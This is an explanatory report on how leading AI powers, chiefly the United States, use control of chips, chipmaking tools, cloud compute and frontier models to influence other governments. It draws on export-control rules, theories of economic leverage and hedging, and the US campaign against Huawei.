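# How leading AI powers and companies influence other governments

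## Who controls AI supply and what influence means

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department made shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil subject to its permission. Singapore's government said the next day that it was studying the measure and exploring "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* in The Business Times.

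The most capable AI systems run on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres that cost billions of dollars. A handful of countries design those chips, manufacture them or own the data centres, and only the United States and China have more than a few companies that train leading models. Other countries buy or rent what they use. Governments and companies that control part of this supply can influence other governments by offering it, attaching conditions to it or refusing it. The United States controls far more of it than anyone else, with China a distant second. The European Union's influence comes mainly from the rules it sets for its large market and from one Dutch company's chipmaking machines. Since about 2018 these powers have tried both dictating terms and sharing access while accepting limits on themselves, and which approach serves them better is disputed.

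### The supply chain, link by link

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a data-centre chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022.

Chip design is largely an American business. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and attributes over 60 percent of it to Nvidia. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, account for much of the remainder. China's main alternative is Huawei. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chip designers can withhold their chips, and US companies can also withhold the software that engineers use to design chips. In July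 2025, the US government fined the design-software maker Cadence $95 million for unlicensed sales to Chinese entities.

Chipmaking depends on lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Applied Materials and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make other tools that chip factories need. All of these companies can refuse to ship machines or service those they have sold, but they lose revenue if they do. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* puts China's share of 2025 revenue at 29.1 percent for ASML and more than 40 percent for Tokyo Electron, and reports that the three largest US toolmakers together took in nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. The United States does not control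 the supply of chipmaking tools alone. A presidential proclamation in the Federal Register (2026) describes US capacity in advanced lithography and etching tools as insufficient to meet domestic demand.

Fabrication, the manufacture of the chips, is the narrowest point in the supply chain. Stanford HAI notes that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those Nvidia designs. The United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips of all kinds that it needs, according to the same Federal Register proclamation. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, and South Korean firms are prominent suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

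Cloud companies buy the finished chips and rent out their use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A cloud company can close a customer's account or decline to build data centers in a country. Its customers include AI developers, most of whom do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

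Frontier models are the most capable AI models at any given time. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Most frontier developers keep their models on their own or rented servers and let customers query them over the internet, so they can cut off a customer's access. The US government can order them to do this, and in effect it did in June 2026, when a licence requirement led the US developer Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for every user in the world. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes from that episode that access is a privilege the producing state can withdraw within days, even from its allies. Segal adds that the firms themselves could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxation or content moderation,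 though he gives no example.

Open-weight models are the exception. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer releases the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

Applications, the products that people and offices use, are the least concentrated link in AI supply. Thousands of firms in many countries write them, and a customer who loses one can usually find another. But an application that relies on another company's frontier model stops working when that model becomes unavailable. This happened to businesses and government users in allied countries in June 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that they had no contractual remedy. Revenue is more concentrated than development. According to Epoch AI's figures, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what the two US developers OpenAI and Anthropic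 earn together, counting consumer apps, model access, corporate contracts and other sources.

### How concentrated compute is

Epoch AI's newest estimate, from October 2026, is that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world. The estimate is based on customs records and data on domestic production.

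An older estimate, that the United States and China together hold 90 percent, still circulates. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens with this figure. It comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters, with about 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. The newer estimate counts chips delivered and the older one counts known clusters, so the difference between them is not evidence that China's share fell.

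The American figure is fairly solid, since both methods put it near three-quarters. The Chinese figure is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using the cluster data, warns that the Chinese entries cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, or 12 percent of Stanford HAI's 17.1 million. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so if China's stock of legal and domestically made chips is held fixed, its share would be between 9 and 17 percent.

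The location of AI chips also matters to a government that wants its data processed under its own law. The best count of cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which a cloud company serves an area, is from 2024, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that they found public cloud regions in 39 countries, but regions with AI chips in only 30. The United States and China together had 49 regions with AI chips, and all other countries had 52. They sorted the world into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training models, a "Compute South" with chips good only for running them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither, which includes most countries. Building has continued since, so the number of host countries is probably higher now. A region may also belong to an American company, which is then subject to both the host government and the American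 one.

### How a US export licence works

Most of Washington's influence over these links comes from one legal instrument, the export control, which requires government permission before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on AI chips. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and an exporter has to check what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and how they will use it. If any of the answers triggers the requirement, the exporter applies for a licence and officials decide whether to grant it.

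Licence decisions depend heavily on the review policy. Officials reject applications under a "presumption of denial" unless there is a strong reason to approve them, while in "case-by-case" review they weigh the particulars and set conditions. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The exporter must show that the sale will not reduce production capacity for US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. A company that exports without a required licence can be fined up to twice the value of the goods. Applied Materials paid that maximum, about $252 million, in February 2026 for sending chipmaking machines through its Korean subsidiary to a Chinese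 company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations for which BIS usually refuses licences.

A number decides which chips count as advanced. US law calls it total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. The official note, reprinted by the customs broker Gomsa (2026), uses this example because 4,800 is the score at which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) puts a data-centre chip under the tightest control. The score multiplies by bits because a chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a bare count of operations would depend on which format the maker chose to report. Three further conventions prevent other distortions of the score. A multiplication combined with an addition counts as two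 operations. If different number formats give different scores, the highest applies. And the count assumes that the chip processes every number in a table, including the zeros, though makers like to advertise the higher speed they get by skipping them.

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, which often limits an AI system more than arithmetic does, so the official note defines memory bandwidth as a separate measure.

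US export controls also apply to companies outside the United States, including German and Taiwanese ones. They still cover an item after it has been exported, so a Malaysian firm that resells a controlled chip to a neighbouring country, or even to another firm in Malaysia, may need an American licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover a product made wholly abroad if it is the direct result of US technology or software, or is made with equipment derived from them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that this applies even to a product that has no American parts and never passes through the country. Since TSMC and its rivals all use American tools and design software, the rule covers practically every advanced chip on the market. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes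 that the November rule kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for AI chips.

The third reason is that the control can depend on where a company's parent is based. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement therefore applies to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

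Between 2020 and 2024, the German engineering group Bosch shipped about $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates, which are on the Entity List. The goods were ordinary parts for phones and cars, but US export rules covered them even though they were produced outside the United States. Bosch reported itself, and in June 2026 it agreed to pay BIS a $36 million penalty. Foreign firms comply because they need American tools and customers, and being listed could cut them off from both. The November rule raises the possibility of import restrictions and Entity List designations in response to countries that tolerate evasion. The United States still claims jurisdiction over manufacturers that have learned to do without American inputs and buyers, but it has little to threaten them with.

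### Imposing and deferential influence

Influencing a government means getting it to act differently than it otherwise would. The ways of doing this with AI supply fall along a scale. The terms for the two ends of the scale have only working definitions, as neither law nor settled scholarly usage fixes their meaning.

*Imposing influence* changes another government's conduct through penalties, denial, or rules it did not agree to. For Singapore, the November rule is an example. *Deferential influence* wins another government's alignment by offering access while respecting its rules, or by making a binding commitment not to exploit a lead. Pure examples are rare, and the open-weight release comes closest. CNAS finds that 14 of the 25 government-backed model projects that disclose what they built on used Llama, a family of open-weight models from the US company Meta. Those governments can run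 and alter their copies at home, and Meta cannot take them back. However, Meta had its own commercial reasons for the release, and no state promised anything. A similar arrangement between states would be something like the negotiated access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend to small and middle powers.

*Conditional access* lies between the ends, with the stronger side supplying what the other wants as long as the other meets certain terms. In July 2026 BIS cleared the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, and the Emirates reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American data centres. The November rule then imposed a licence requirement on the country but exempted transactions that involve only pre-approved entities (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

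To place a measure on the scale, it helps to ask whether the other government agreed to the terms and whether the stronger side can change them alone. The Emirates agreed, but Washington can still change the terms alone, so the case falls in the middle, closer to the imposing end. One measure can also affect neighbours differently. The November rule exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports them. Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore said in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* (The Business Times) that two companies in one Singapore building could face quite different rules.

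### Accommodation, resistance and hedging

Governments subject to this influence respond in three broad ways, which they often combine. *Accommodation* means accepting a leading power's terms, as Singapore did in November 2026. Its ministries opened talks with the US authorities, said they did not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' laws, and did not dispute Washington's right to make the rule. The telecoms company Singtel, which runs a computing platform for Singapore's public sector, said it would work with the government to obtain the licences.

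*Resistance* means opposing the terms or replacing what the other side supplies. China has replaced the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in real use. The shift was only partly China's choice, since Nvidia's official sales there had paused after Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had been selling in China.

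*Hedging* means keeping ties and alternatives with several powers, so that no single one can do too much damage by pulling out. South Korea's government funds a programme to build Korean models from scratch. One result is A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters from a consortium led by SK Telecom, whose weights are free to download. Its technical report lists reducing reliance on foreign proprietary models as an aim. SK Telecom trained it on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s, so South Korea became somewhat less dependent on foreign models but still relied on foreign chips. Many governments are accepting a similar trade-off. "Sovereign AI" projects are publicly funded efforts to build national capacity in compute, models or data. CNAS (2026) counted 16 governments behind such projects in 2023, and 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026. By then, Nvidia was supplying the chips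 for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

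## Theories of how dependence becomes political leverage

Governments that pay for sovereign AI projects are protecting themselves against a supplier that might one day use their dependence against them. Scholars have studied that danger since the 1940s, mostly in trade and finance. They largely agree on where leverage comes from but disagree about how long it lasts once a government uses it. A leading power can keep imposing terms on customers who cannot leave, but it may do better to restrain itself if they can.

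### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman made the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that gaining from trade makes a country vulnerable, because it loses those gains if the trade stops. He called this the influence effect, which the economist Barry Eichengreen describes as a dominant state's ability to structure its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s had become the dominant trading partner of several small countries in south-eastern Europe. Stopping trade can hurt a small country far more than its large partner, because the same shipments may make up half of the small country's imports and one percent of the large country's exports.

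Hirschman advised small countries to defend themselves by keeping any single great power from taking too large a share of their trade. He devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is, now known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. In its modern form, it squares each partner's share and adds the results. A country with 80 percent of its trade with one partner and 20 percent with another scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while one that trades equally with four partners scores 0.25. The index does not measure how hard a supplier is to replace. A country can safely buy all its wheat from one neighbour because many others sell wheat, but it may have no other supplier of AI chips, even if they are a small part of its imports.

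### Hubs, surveillance and cut-off

Hirschman looked mainly at pairs of countries. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that a state can also draw power from a hub, a point in a network that everyone else must pass through, and called the use of this power weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

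A hub that gives governments political leverage can form without anyone planning it. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built its own system for sending payment messages and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its competitors in Europe and America worried about depending on it, so they set up a cooperative, SWIFT, with headquarters near Brussels. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. The banks had avoided depending on one competitor, but governments could now use the shared system against whole countries. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions.

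Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a government can use a hub. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe all the others. Or it can shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal or physical control over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let the government use that control. States that share control of the hubs may have to act together. Washington, for example, needed European consent to cut anyone off from SWIFT. On the internet, it could act alone to collect enormous amounts of foreign data from American technology and telecoms companies, but it lacked the institutions to make those companies shut other countries out. Several administrations also thought open networks served American interests better.

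Judged by these conditions, the United States is well placed in AI chips. BIS has the legal powers, and the foreign direct product rule lets it claim authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. ASML's lithography machines are also a hub, but the company is Dutch, so Washington does best with Dutch cooperation. The United States can also do some surveillance, because licence applications and cloud companies' customer records contain information about who uses how much compute.

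Other markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has so many sellers that there is no single point of control. Open-weight models also have no single point of control once people have downloaded them.

The main dispute is over how long a hub keeps its power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who wrote the classic liberal account of interdependence, expected lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman expect the opposite in the short and medium term, because each new user makes the hub more useful to the next and nobody wants to be the only one to leave. There is evidence for both views in AI. The big American cloud companies' share of the world's compute has grown, while Huawei has overtaken Nvidia inside China. Farrell and Newman's account allows for such shifts, since it holds that states stay in a network only while the benefits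 outweigh the drawbacks. They saw an early case in 2018, when a US ban on supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE seems to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

### Exporting rules through a market

The European Union has fewer AI hubs than the United States but a large market. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) explains how such a market can spread its rules abroad without a treaty or a threat, a process Bradford calls the Brussels Effect. The process requires five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large domestic market, officials able to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It must also regulate something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to keep different standards for different markets.

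When all five hold, a company that wants European customers meets the European standard everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto effect, and one of her examples is the removal of soft-plastic toys from McDonald's children's meals in the United States. A de jure effect may follow, in which exporters that have already paid to comply lobby their own governments to adopt the same rule, so that competitors who sell only at home have to pay too. Often this doesn't happen. American privacy and competition law didn't change, for example, even though American companies did much of their business by European rules.

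Bradford rejects the charge of "regulatory imperialism", arguing that the EU was mainly building its own internal market and that its foreign influence was largely a by-product. She places the effect between cooperation and coercion, because companies comply reluctantly to avoid losing the European market, but the EU doesn't threaten any government. The effect is therefore a strong tool for changing how companies behave but a weak one for changing what a particular government does. The last condition is doubtful for AI, because a developer can sometimes release a model or feature everywhere except Europe, so the EU's AI Act is a test of the theory.

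### The outside option

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put the problem of leverage into mathematics. Their model runs in three steps. Governments set policies for their own firms, such as a subsidy for a domestic supplier or a limit on buying from the leading power. The leader then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which the firm must meet certain demands or lose everything the leader supplies. The demands may be payments, changes in what the firm buys, or political concessions. Firms then decide, and production follows. A firm accepts as long as

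V − T ≥ V₀

where V is the value of its business with access, T is the cost of the demands, and V₀ is the value of its business without access, its outside option. The most the leader can demand is T = V − V₀. If it demands that much, the firm keeps only V₀, however valuable access may be.

The leader wants a wide gap between V and V₀. It can widen the gap by improving its own supply or by keeping the alternatives weak, for instance by selling so cheaply that foreign industries never grow to an efficient size. The other government has reason to support a domestic supplier even when the leader's product is better, because a higher V₀ protects its firms even if they never use the alternative.

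Many of these systems work better the more people use them, so when one country withdraws, the system becomes less useful to the rest and they have more reason to withdraw too. The economists call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the simplest version of their model, every country abandons the leader's system entirely. The leader collects nothing, and the world ends up worse off than if no country had been able to coerce the others. They describe this as an extreme case of a general tendency, and the result depends on the assumption that the leader would otherwise take the whole gap.

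Their most useful result for a government choosing where to diversify is that power rises very steeply near full control. Suppose the leader supplies a share ω of a country's imports of some input and withdraws it. The cost of that basket of imports then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can swap one country's supply for another's, and a higher σ means easier swapping. For financial services Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78. Losing a supplier of half the basket then multiplies its cost by about 2.4, losing a supplier of 85 percent by about 11, and losing a supplier of 95 percent by about 47. For goods, with σ at 6, the last two figures are only 1.5 and 1.8. Their calculations with 2019 data show finance as an important source of American power, while almost all of China's comes from manufacturing. They do not estimate σ for AI chips. It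 is probably low over a year or two, since so few companies make comparable chips, and in that case a modest second source of supply would remove much more leverage than its market share suggests.

### Hedging

Most governments hedge instead of cutting ties with a leading power to improve their outside option. The political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik, who studied how Malaysia and Singapore dealt with China's rise, describes hedging as pursuing several policies whose effects offset one another when stakes and uncertainty are both high. A government may deepen trade with one power while strengthening defence ties with another, so that being wrong about either one does not ruin it.

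Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies similar reasoning to AI in South Korea, Singapore and India. Governments do not know which technology will win, whose rules will become the norm or which alignment will secure access to chips. An early commitment could lock them into the losing side, so some deliberately stay ambiguous. Tran describes three strategies: delaying commitments, aligning with a power only on some matters, and mediating between rival systems of rules. The third depends on outsiders being unable to fully inspect the most capable models. A state with trusted auditors and certifiers can then offer a service that both sides need, which gives it some influence as well as protection. How much influence is hard to say, because a great power can ignore a certificate.

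### Why a leader may bind itself

Hedging reduces the leader's leverage, so the leader benefits from making hedging unnecessary. The political scientist John Ikenberry developed this argument in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars. The winning state is briefly strong enough to dictate terms, but the others fear that it will dominate or abandon them. It can ease both fears by joining institutions that limit its own freedom of action. In return, the weaker states accept an order that favours the winner, and the order may outlast the winner's superiority.

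Clayton and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which the leader promises to take only a fixed fraction of what access is worth (the gap between V and V₀) instead of all of it. If the fraction is small enough, other countries keep using the leader's system and everyone gains, including the leader, even when the rules bind only the leader. The leader earns nothing if the fraction is zero and drives the others out if it is too high, so it has to choose a fraction in between.

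Ikenberry's critics doubt that such promises bind. John Mearsheimer argues that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and do little on their own to constrain the strongest state. If so, weaker states would be foolish to rely on them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, access to a leader's AI supply is worth 100 to a state, and the best alternative is worth 60. The leader can therefore demand concessions worth up to 40. If the state spends 12 to raise the value of its alternative to 80, the leader can demand only 20. The state then keeps 100 − 20 − 12 = 68, compared with 60 if it does nothing, so it spends the 12.

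The leader can prevent this by credibly limiting its demand to 32. The state then keeps 68 without building anything, which is as good as hedging. (At exactly 32 it is indifferent, so a careful leader would ask for slightly less.)

| Course | Leader receives | State keeps | Spent on the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demand on a state that has not hedged | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| State expects the full demand and hedges | 20 | 68 | 12 |
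| Leader credibly limits its demand | 32 | 68 | 0 |

In this example, a leader gets 32 if it can commit to restraint and 20 if it cannot. The difference of 12 is what the state would have spent on its alternative. Restraint serves the leader's own interest here because the leader keeps the whole saving.

The result depends on whether hedging improves the state's alternative by more than the state spends on it. Suppose the options are poor, and spending 12 would raise the state's alternative only from 60 to 65. Hedging would leave the state with 53 instead of 60, so it accepts the full demand and the leader collects 40. The leader would lose 8 and gain nothing by promising to stop at 32. A weak initial alternative is not enough to produce this result. A state that could double its alternative from 20 to 40 by spending 12 would still hedge against a demand of 80, so the leader would do better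 to demand only 72. Alternatives also differ between links of the AI supply chain. Tran puts open models five to twelve months behind proprietary ones, while Huawei's output of AI compute is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Leverage over models should therefore be weaker than leverage over chips.

A short time horizon also favours the full demand. If the amounts are yearly and the alternative takes two years to build, a leader that makes the full demand collects 40 in each of the first two years and 20 a year after that, while one that limits its demand collects 32 every year. Over three years the full demand brings in 100 and the limited demand 96, but over four years the limited demand brings in more, 128 to 120. A government that expects to lose office or its technological lead within three years therefore has little reason to hold back.

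If a rival also offers access, and its offer is worth 80 to the state, the leader can get no more than 20, whatever it promises, even if the state builds nothing itself. But rivals make demands too. If the rival would take 15 of that 80, its offer is worth only 65, and the state would still prefer the leader's promise to take only 32, which leaves it with 68. The more the rival demands, the more the leader can demand. Clayton and colleagues leave out this competition by assuming a single leading power.

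Doubt about the promise is the most damaging change. Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that the leader keeps its promise, and assume that a leader who breaks it takes the full 40. The state will refrain from hedging only if the promised demand is at most 40 − 8/p. That limit is 30 at p = 0.8, 24 at p = 0.5, and 20 at p = 0.4. The leader could get 20 without promising anything, so when p is below 0.4, an honest leader gains nothing by offering restraint. It would first have to make the promise harder to break, for example by delivering chips in advance or releasing model weights that it cannot recall.

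### The case for imposing and the case for deferring

The example assumes that the leader wants something in return for access. Often it wants to stop something, such as a military use of its chips or the spread of a competitor's equipment, and then a promise to keep supplying would defeat the purpose. In a companion paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) study a leader who is harmed whenever another country adopts a rival's technology, using Huawei's network equipment in a small European country as an illustration. The equipment becomes more attractive as more firms use it, so each firm that gives it up under pressure makes it less attractive to the others. Because no firm takes this into account, the leader can press them one at a time and get more than their government would have conceded. Pressing the government instead lets the leader threaten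 an industry that depends on the leader and demand changes in one that does not.

This is a strong argument for imposing, and it applies well to a technology whose harm would be hard to undo. Its weakness is that the economists assume a government does nothing in advance to protect its firms, an assumption they call "not innocuous". A government that has seen the method used elsewhere is unlikely to stay passive. Pressure on a rival great power can also make war more likely.

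Inertia also helps a leading power impose its demands. Farrell and Newman observe that European governments tolerated American sanctions on European companies because they gained more from the American-led financial system than they lost. If leaving a hub takes ten years and requires many others to cooperate, the leading power can make quite a few demands before anyone leaves.

The case for deferring depends on how many countries are watching. Suppose the leader in the example deals with ten identical states and has promised each of them to stop at 32, for a total of 320. If it breaks its promise to one state and takes 40, it gains 8. If the other nine then expect the same treatment and hedge, each yields 20 instead of 32, and the leader loses 108. The reactions of allies matter most. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States would lose its hubs most quickly if allies reconsidered their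 exposure, because West European states already control important hubs or could credibly build their own. In AI, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold comparable positions.

Pressure cannot obtain everything. *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (Fang and Zhang, 2025) argues that a state leads in technology only when others accept its norms, and that buying or copying its products does not count as acceptance. Toyota studied Ford's assembly line and imported American machinery, then surpassed the American carmakers. A government that buys American chips under American conditions may likewise be planning to replace them. But acceptance is slow to win and hard to measure, and a leader worried about next year's military balance may not care about it.

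Together, these theories suggest that a leading power should treat countries unequally. It benefits from restraint toward states that control a hub, have an offer from a rival, or could cheaply build an alternative. A state with none of these advantages has little to bargain with beyond the leading power's concern for its own reputation, and may find even a second-rate alternative supplier worth the money.

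## US chip controls and the alignment of allies, 2018–2024

From 2018 to 2020, the United States pressed its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their mobile networks. It threatened them openly, with mixed results. From 2022, it asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips. This time it negotiated in private and let its own companies lose sales before its allies' companies did, and it got most of what it wanted.

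### The campaign against Huawei

Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment in 2012, and by the late 2010s many operators planned to use its products in their 5G mobile networks. US officials feared that Chinese intelligence could use the equipment as a back door, because Chinese laws of 2014 and 2017 require companies to help with intelligence gathering. The US government wanted its allies to ban the equipment altogether.

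The best-known US threat went to Germany. In March 2019 the US ambassador, Richard Grenell, wrote to the German government that it could lose access to American intelligence if it gave Huawei 5G contracts, according to CNN's *US warns Germany that using Huawei tech will come at a cost* (2019). Michael Grosse-Brömer, a politician from Chancellor Merkel's party, replied that Germany needed no "tips from US ambassadors", DW reported. Germany did not impose a ban. Berlin did not reach an agreement with its operators until July 2024, when they agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

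Some other allies acted without much prompting. Australia banned Huawei before the United States did, and Japan excluded it just as firmly but quietly, while South Korea did little. *Decoupling from China*, which compares the three, concludes that American diplomatic pressure does not explain the differences. *The US Way or Huawei?* (2023) covers 70 states and tests several explanations, including Hirschman's argument that trade dependence shapes foreign policy. States that relied on American security guarantees were much more likely to reject Huawei. Trade with China had at most a small effect, and trade with the United States had none. These governments may have feared losing American protection or simply shared the American view of China, and the pattern fits both explanations.

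Britain at first compromised on Huawei. In January 2020 it kept the company out of the sensitive core of its 5G networks and capped its share of the access network, which connects phones to masts, at 35 percent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Britain is America's closest intelligence partner, so its decision helped other European governments that wanted a middle course to justify one.

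In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List for causing unlicensed exports from the United States to Iran. The listing stopped most American sales to Huawei, but many foreign suppliers could still sell to it. A year later BIS extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American software or equipment, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2020) reported.

Two months after that, Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, the American rule would force Huawei to rebuild its supply chain with parts that British security experts did not trust, so they could no longer vouch for its equipment. The experts had considered the risk manageable in January, before the rule changed the product. Ministers may also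 have welcomed a technical reason for doing what Washington wanted. Still, cutting off the supplier led to a ban within two months, after more than a year of American lobbying had failed.

### How a chip made in Taiwan falls under US law

BIS used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. The rule dates from the Cold War and for decades covered mainly military goods. If Huawei designs a phone chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, TSMC may need an American licence to deliver it.

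To determine whether US law covers a chip, TSMC first has to look at how the chip was made. The law applies if the chip is the "direct product" of listed American technology or software, such as design software. It also applies if the factory used at least one essential machine that is a direct product of such technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) counts even testing equipment as essential, and the rule applies whether the machine was made in California or Malaysia. In practice, almost every advanced chip meets this test.

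TSMC then has to consider who is involved in the sale. Huawei's entry on the Entity List is marked "footnote 1". The rule applies if TSMC knows that a company with that mark is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, or that the chip will go into something such a company makes or orders. Under US export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so TSMC can't protect itself by not asking.

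If the sale meets both tests, TSMC needs a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will probably refuse. According to the bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, officials consider applications case by case if the items can support only 4G or older networks. The rule therefore held back Huawei's newest products more than its older ones. It also covers unfinished wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, so TSMC can't avoid it by sending wafers to another firm for finishing if it knows that the chips are for Huawei.

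The May 2020 version of the rule targeted chips that Huawei designed. In August 2020 BIS extended it to chips designed by other companies, which Huawei could otherwise have bought. By then almost any product of a modern electronics factory could fall under the rule if Huawei was the customer. In 2023, for example, the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei ordinary hard drives. Seagate had coated the disks in Singapore on machines that were direct products of controlled technology.

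In October 2022 BIS added a version of the foreign direct product rule that depended on the chip and its destination, whoever the buyer was. It covers advanced computing chips bound for China and other listed countries. Since 2023 it has also covered chips bound for companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the companies operate. This version is easier to defend in international law, which lets a state regulate foreign conduct that threatens its security. Selling a chip for a supercomputer that models nuclear explosions fits that description much better than selling a hard drive does.

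### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls from particular Chinese companies to the whole country. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022) lists nine measures, which amount to four main restrictions. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or to send certain listed items for use in a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that made processors at 16 nanometres or below, short-term memory at 18 nanometres or below, or storage memory with 128 layers or more. Americans needed a licence to help such factories, even if they supplied nothing made in the United States.

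BIS justified the controls on military and human rights grounds, saying that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The agency also argued that exporters often can't tell what a chip is for because China deliberately merges civilian and military research. Three weeks before the controls, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had called for America to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, instead of staying a couple of generations ahead. That goal left the US with little to offer China in exchange for cooperation. BIS officials tied the controls to Sullivan's goal in a public briefing, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

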